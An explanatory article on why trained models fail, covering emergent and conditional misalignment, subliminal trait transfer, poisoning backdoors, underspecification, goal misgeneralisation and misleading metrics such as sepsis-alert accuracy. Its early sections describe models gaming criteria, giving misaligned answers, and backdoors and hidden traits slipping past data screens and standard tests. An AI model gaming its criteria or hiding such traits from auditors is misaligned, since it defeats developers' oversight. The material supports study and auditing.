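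A repaired model may still misbehave in contexts that the standard tests don't cover. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of the standard questions. But when instructed to format its answers as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time.

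The cue can be an everyday subject. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o answered "How do I make a quick buck?" harmlessly, but gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the original control, in which users had asked for insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on that data appeared aligned on the standard questions but was misaligned 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%. The control data was therefore less harmless than it had first seemed, at least for GPT-4.1.

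Later training on harmless conversations left much less misalignment. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction, about ten times its rate without that instruction. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. This worked well when the instruction was absent, but the behaviour returned when the instruction was present, and sometimes when a harmless sentence with similar wording was. Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies can be worth using because they reduce misalignment overall.

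### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can transfer traits not mentioned in the outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on them. The student showed a preference for owls about 60% of the time, according to 80,000 Hours.

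A trait normally passes from teacher to student only if both start as copies of the same model. Transmission was far weaker between, for example, a GPT model and a Llama model. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers have no ordinary meaning related to owls, because both models learned from similar text and should have picked up the same associations. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the original study's own checks of the data, including asking other language models to judge it, couldn't find the trait either.

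Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the transfer could work. A network represents text internally as long lists of numbers, *h*. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts those numbers, on average over many prompts *x*, by

v = average of [h(owl instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

This shift makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as the same network can match the altered number sequences by learning a similar shift, which makes it talk about owls too. When the researchers removed *v* from the teacher while it was writing, the trait barely transferred. In a different network, the same shift wouldn't affect the numbers in the same way, so a student that started as that network wouldn't learn the trait by matching the teacher's numbers.

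How often this happens outside the laboratory is unclear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original network fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training system prompt, and in 12.9% without it. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one in a version of the same model. The effect seems to be real but fragile, and a developer can't rule it out from the model's name alone.

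### Why the share of bad data says little

Subliminal learning can happen by accident, but someone may also plant bad data deliberately, which is called poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be a vast number of documents.

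*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. At the same average length, 0.1% of the data would have been about 155,000 documents.

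This result has limits. A hundred documents weren't enough, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch languages. Some effects need far more bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the answers were incorrect for health advice and 75% for code. An auditor who knows only that 1% of a dataset is bad therefore can't tell whether that amount is harmless or thousands of times more than is needed to change a model's behaviour.

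Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can make a model's behaviour worse. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

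Their explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. Every list comes with the name Michael, so the student can't tell whether the trait belongs with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. Training favours the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

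L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones of the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent the student's resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The researchers picked those constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model.

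The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the stated criteria of harmless tasks under an inoculation prompt. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training data.

The experiments used only two small language models and a small image classifier, and nearly all relied on LoRA. Clean data also doesn't always strengthen a trait. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also cite earlier work in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped subliminal learning. Diluting the training data often helps, but developers can't rely on it.

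### What reading the examples can miss

Many screening methods judge each training example separately. Evans describes an experiment that defeats this approach with about 90 harmless facts, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identifies anyone, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. A model fine-tuned on them gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

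Evans cites a similar case in commercial models. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini models tended to deny that the year was 2026. This tendency passed from one model to another even after the developers had filtered out examples of it. Because the two models had been trained separately, Evans suspects that subtle clues in the meaning of the text got past the filters, and doesn't regard this as a clear case of subliminal learning.

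Screening is still worthwhile for removing openly harmful examples, but it can't show how a model will behave after training on a batch of data that passes. Clarke and colleagues' results mean that even a test model trained on that batch alone can look safe, so auditors need to test a model trained on the full mixture. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest testing it with prompts that resemble each part of the mixture, including its formatting and any special instructions.

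Signs inside the network may also help. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while their ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from how fine-tuning changes a student's weights, without access to the training data. Evans thinks methods that look only inside a network don't yet work well enough to replace behavioural tests. For misalignment that arises by accident, Evans suggests that a very wide range of test prompts might at least reveal some slightly worse behaviour, which auditors could then investigate.

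## Why can sound data still yield a model that fails?

A model can fail even when its training data has no missing groups, bad labels or poisoned examples, because a finite set of examples usually fits many different rules. These rules agree on the training examples and on held-out examples from the same source, but they can disagree on other inputs. Training returns one of these rules, and the developer can't tell from an ordinary test whether it is the one they wanted.

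Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of a photo collection in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A classifier can label nearly every photo correctly by using either the object or the background, so the collection doesn't establish whether "bird" refers to the animal or to the trees behind it. The developer knows which is meant, but has to supply that information separately. The features a model should rely on also vary by task, since shape matters most for birds, while colour is sensible to rely on for traffic signs.

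### The formal definition

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the problem in terms of expected loss. Let *H* be all the models that the chosen architecture can represent. The near-optimal models are those whose expected loss on the training distribution is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest possible:

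H* = { h in H : E[L(h(x), y)] ≤ lowest possible value + ε }

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of *H\**. This matters when the members behave differently on inputs from outside the training distribution. *H\** may well contain a model that does exactly what the developer wants, but the pipeline selects models by their loss, and all the members have nearly the same loss. The choice among them is therefore arbitrary. It often depends on the random seed, a number used to generate the network's initial settings and the order of the training examples.

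Teney and colleagues propose measuring underspecification as the fraction of *H* filled by the largest set of models that all have low loss on the training and validation data but nearly always disagree on inputs from elsewhere. This definition is hard to apply literally, because three models that answer yes or no can't all disagree with one another about the same input. In practice, the researchers count how many models they can train that fit the data but rely on different features. For questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but used different parts of the image.

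D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. One of their examples of a mismatch is the surgical ink in the skin-cancer images. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out images, so retraining should produce the same defect every time. In an underspecified pipeline, a good model can score as well as a bad one, and retraining with a new random seed may be enough to produce the good one.

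Retraining a model several times helps to distinguish underspecification from a mismatch. If the retrained models fail to different degrees, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail to a similar degree, the cause may be a mismatch, but it may also be a learning method that consistently selects the wrong rule when a better one would score equally well.

The distinction also affects the repair. Removing a feature that is predictive in the training data will usually lower the test score, but choosing a better member of *H\** need not. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested this on the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect that, all else being equal, a later stage of cancer never improves a patient's chance of surviving ten years. A neural network and a model built from decision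 trees, trained on the same data, both broke this rule, but in different ways.

The researchers then surveyed clinicians about which features should only raise or only lower the prediction, and added the answers to the decision-tree model as constraints. The constrained model performed no worse, so the data had allowed a model that met the clinicians' expectations, but nothing in the original pipeline favored it. Besides underspecification, noise and the selection of patients could also have contributed to the strange curves.

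### The epidemic example

The clearest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues involves no neural network. Epidemiologists often use a model that divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered. It has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

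dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. This fits β = 0.2 and D = 10, because 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1. It also fits β = 0.6 and D = 2, because 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. Infections double about once a week in both cases, so the early counts give the forecaster no reason to prefer either pair of values.

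The two epidemics later diverge. Let *R* = βD, which is the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections peak when new cases exactly balance recoveries, which happens once the susceptible share *s* = S/N has fallen to 1/R. Dividing the equation for infections by the one for susceptible people, dS/dt = −β(S/N)I, and integrating gives the infected share at any point as 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Substituting s = 1/R gives the peak:

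peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

The first pair of values gives R = 2 and a peak of about 15% of the population, or roughly 153,000 people infected at once in a city of a million. The second gives R = 1.2 and a peak of about 1.5%, or roughly 15,000 people.

For their version, D'Amour and colleagues generated the case counts from this same model, so the data were sound and the forecaster had the right equations. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, which adjusts the unknowns in small steps to reduce the error, the forecast still depended on the starting value of *D*. More precise counts from the first weeks would barely have helped. Epidemiologists narrow down *D* with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

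### Identical training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real pipelines have the same problem. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the random choices in fine-tuning. They then ran stress tests, which check for required behaviour that the ordinary held-out test does not cover. Most of these tests used corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

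| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on the held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was about twenty times larger. The copies that did slightly better on the held-out images weren't reliably better on the corrupted ones, so a developer couldn't have used the held-out score to pick a robust copy.

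Even so, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, and their average drop of 56 points is much larger than the differences between them. BiT's extra training data made it far more accurate on every stress test, an improvement that no change of seed gave ResNet-50. BiT's copies still varied, though, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than ResNet-50's.

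Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 26%, so many of the disagreements there must have been between two wrong answers.

The arbitrary choice can also be which inputs a model uses, rather than its seed. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores to predict the pressure inside a person's eye, using data from the UK Biobank. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so researchers usually group them and keep one from each group. Any member of a group predicts about equally well in the population that supplied the data, but only some may affect the eye. Each score used a different selection of variants. The scores performed similarly on held-out British participants but much less consistently on non-British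 ones. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random selection for British participants but no better for the others.

In medicine, the team fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the initial settings. Clinics use different cameras, so the researchers tested the copies on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test. There were only 287 of them, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference. Two of the copies, either of which a clinic could have received, gave similarly reliable risk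 estimates for every familiar camera, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

Two models that make the same decision may rely on different features. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on financial data, such as records of loan defaults, changing only the random seed. The networks were about equally accurate, but standard explanation methods often gave conflicting accounts of which features had driven a prediction. A rejected applicant could therefore get advice that depended on the bank's random seed. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the explanations more consistent without reducing accuracy.

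### Preferences built into the method

Learning methods usually favor some near-optimal models over others. Every method has an inductive bias, meaning the properties that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. Some bias is necessary because no finite set of examples can determine what to predict for a new one. Problems arise when the bias favors models other than those the developer would prefer.

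Suppose a model predicts *y* by adding two weighted features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true answer is always x₁, but in the training data x₂ happens to equal x₁. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Half of every prediction then depends on a feature that has nothing to do with the answer. If someone had recorded x₂ in different units, so that x₂ = 2x₁, training would have ended at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, and the irrelevant feature would supply 80% of the prediction. Retraining from zero gives the same weights each time, so comparing retrained copies would not expose the fault.

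Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models use unreliable features even in easy tasks that they could solve without them. They analysed simple classifiers trained by gradient descent and traced the problem to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation creates in the data.

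Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules over complicated ones. This simplicity bias is often useful, because a simple rule that fits many examples is more likely to hold for new ones than a memorised list of answers. But a background of trees may be simpler to detect than the shape of a bird, so a network may learn to rely on the trees.

What counts as simple depends on the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A second rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, as in "(())". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then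 gave them strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

Some networks had learned to count and others to check the nesting. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, and those with two layers learned it more often than those with three. Weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers but nesting more likely in networks with two. The seed also affected which rule a network learned. A few one-layer networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. This rule gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ordinary strings, so the networks couldn't have been using it on those. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

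Fitting one model to unlike groups, the cause of aggregation bias, also assumes that the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in every group. For example, a blood measurement might have the same distribution in two groups of patients but relate differently to risk. In the group that makes up 90% of the data, risk rises by one point for each unit of the measurement, and in the other it falls by one point. The best single straight line has a slope of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so it predicts that risk rises with the measurement even in the smaller group, where it falls. Retraining on more data from the same groups in the same proportions gives the same line.

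Compressing a network after training can cause learning bias. Developers often do this by deleting the connections that contribute least, which are likely to include those needed only for rare cases. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues found that heavily compressed image classifiers could keep similar overall accuracy while behaving very differently on a small subset of images. Developers will miss this change if they test only the original network or measure only average accuracy.

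### Goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Underspecification can leave an agent competent but pursuing the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

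Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training data favoured the coin as the goal. The reward was correct, since it was given only for collecting coins. In the new levels the agent could still jump and dodge as well as before, but it used these skills to pursue a goal nobody had intended, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. This can be more hazardous than a plain loss of ability, because an agent that has lost its skills can't do as much damage.

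Retraining may not reveal this problem either. If running right is easier to learn than recognising a coin, the model could learn the same wrong goal with every random seed. The developer has to notice that running right and reaching the coin coincide in the training levels, and then separate them, for example by moving the coin.

### Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

There is strong evidence that held-out tests are a better guide than all this suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on data from a different distribution. Accuracy was usually lower on the second test, but by a predictable amount. After a standard rescaling, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models when the second test was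 a recreation of CIFAR-10, a popular set of small images. It explained 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on pictures from later years. Changing a model's size, settings or length of training moved it along the line but rarely off it. If this held everywhere, improving a model's held-out accuracy would usually be the best way to prepare it for new conditions.

These results are compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' because the two teams compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 had accuracies within a fraction of a point of each other. A line can show that a model with 90% accuracy will probably beat one with 70% on new images, but not which of two models with 75.9% will be more accurate on pixelated images. The seed also made little difference to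 average accuracy on some shifts, and the standard deviation on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points.

But Miller and colleagues also found cases where held-out accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on new data. In the most worrying case, models looked for breast cancer in tissue images and were then tested on images from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so the random seed didn't fully explain it. Training on artificially altered copies of the images reduced the variation considerably. The relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data was also weak for some artificial corruptions. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, a linear fit explained 88.1%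 of the variation among pretrained models but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch.

Models with higher accuracy on held-out data sometimes perform worse on data from a different distribution. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found this in several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and proved conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data. A model that uses irrelevant features to fit the noise makes more errors when those features change.

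Two papers from 2025 question what the straight lines mean. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the lines often result from averaging over very different examples. Their method searches a shifted test set for subsets on which accuracy no longer tracks the held-out score, and it found subsets whose examples had a recognisable theme. Such a search tends to find exceptions, so it can't show how often they matter in use, but a common theme makes them less likely to be due to chance. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that many popular benchmarks for distribution shift don't include the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so they can't reveal that harm.

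Held-out accuracy therefore seems a good guide when the new inputs are harder or slightly different versions of the old ones, but a poor one when a feature that used to predict the answer no longer does. Developers often don't know beforehand which kind of change they will face. The tissue images suggest that moving to a new hospital can make a predictive feature stop working.

### Seed-to-seed variation in language models

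Early evidence on language models came from BERT, a Google model with 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. Part of the variation came from the random seed used in pretraining, which developers can't change if they download a pretrained model.

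Small models can learn different rules from the same training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The cruder rule turns "The girl who can swim is tall" into "Can the girl who swim is tall?" In one setting, they trained six-layer networks with 80 random seeds. On sentences for which the two rules give different questions, most of these networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

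The same team tested a less artificial case with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the last part of the network 80 times and each time continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version answered in the required format, while others almost never did. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did so, but they varied in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions. Even in the larger model, then, learning a skill from few training examples could depend on chance. However, resetting part of a network only approximates training it again from the beginning.

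Full pretraining runs are more stable on average. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent between seeds, except in two runs that had visible trouble during training. Agreement on individual answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may have come from guessing, because these models are weak. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that predictions from different seeds grew more alike again late in training for larger models, but never did for smaller ones. Predictions remained less consistent for rare words than for common ones.

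Seeds can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning increased compliance for every seed. But in the most extreme case, two models whose training differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this difference may reflect randomness in how the models generate their answers. Even so, a developer who tested one copy and released another could misjudge the released model's safety.

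In results from 2026, the variation depended heavily on what the test measured. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical patterns under 96 training conditions and found mostly small differences. The larger ones tended to occur on patterns the models had learned poorly. In *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), three versions of a model that answers questions about musical performances had almost the same loss, but their test accuracy was 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%. The version with the lowest training loss had the lowest accuracy, and most of the gap came from questions that required a comparison. Here the ordinary test revealed a difference that a developer looking only at the loss would have missed.

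*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, also with three seeds. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 4.4 percentage points, but with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 2.3 to 27.7 points. Narrowing the interval would take many more runs, and for the largest language models even a second pretraining run is usually too expensive.

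## What goes wrong when success is measured badly?

Developers measure a model's success at least twice, with a loss function or reward during training and with a metric such as accuracy or AUC when deciding whether to release it. If the training measure is bad, the model learns the wrong behaviour, as when the hospital risk score learned to predict spending rather than need. If the metric is bad too, the developers may release the model without noticing the problem.

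### Rare events

Suppose 10,000 patients take a test for an illness that 2% of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of healthy ones. It flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only 160 of the 1,140 patients it flags, or 14%, are ill.

Accuracy is a bad guide here. The test gives the right answer for 160 ill patients and 8,820 healthy ones, which makes it 89.8% accurate. A program that always answers "healthy" is 98% accurate, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would choose the program, although it never finds anyone who is ill.

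The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the prevalence, which is the share of patients who are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a ward where 20% of patients are ill, the same test would give 1,600 true alarms and 800 false ones per 10,000 patients, for a PPV of 67%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a PPV measured elsewhere will apply to its own patients. AUC compares one ill patient with one healthy patient at a time, so it doesn't depend on how rare the illness is, and a hospital can't tell from it how many alarms will be false. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, says that hospitals also need the sensitivity and PPV at the score that would trigger an alert.

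A PPV of 14% isn't necessarily too low. If a missed case costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, an alarm for a patient whose chance of being ill is *p* is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when

p > F / (F + M)

When 14% of alarms are correct, the average alarm is worthwhile if a missed case does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true when the illness is deadly and a false alarm leads to a quick bedside check. But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because staff who have seen many start to ignore new alarms.

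### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. It caught the other 33%, while flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18%. These figures imply that about 12% of the flagged stays involved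 sepsis. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

Epic and the Michigan team used different labels for sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic's good score measured how well the model predicted billing codes, which were a proxy for sepsis.

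*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also lists the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for its poor performance. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model can score well by following their suspicions, but doctors then learn little from its alerts. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

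Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can fine-tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had fine-tuned it. To make the results comparable, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Flagged visits with sepsis (PPV) |
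|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the first at every site, and its AUCs were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But most of its alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, while Oregon had the highest share of correct alerts (PPV) because sepsis was more than three times as common there. If MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity had held at Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of the alerts would have been correct.

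The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each visit once, but nurses deal with individual alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis began within 12 hours, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. When they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, that number fell to between four and eight. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

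The table also leaves out some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the other 70% catches about 42% of the total. An auditor therefore needs to check which patients the 60% sensitivity figure covers.

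The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such errors to both the measure used in pretraining and the tests that developers use afterwards.

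In pretraining, the loss function rewards a model for matching its training text. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear in that text many times, while others appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new.

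Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the remaining 400, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 20% right. The model that guesses scores 680 rather than 600, even though it gives 320 wrong answers.

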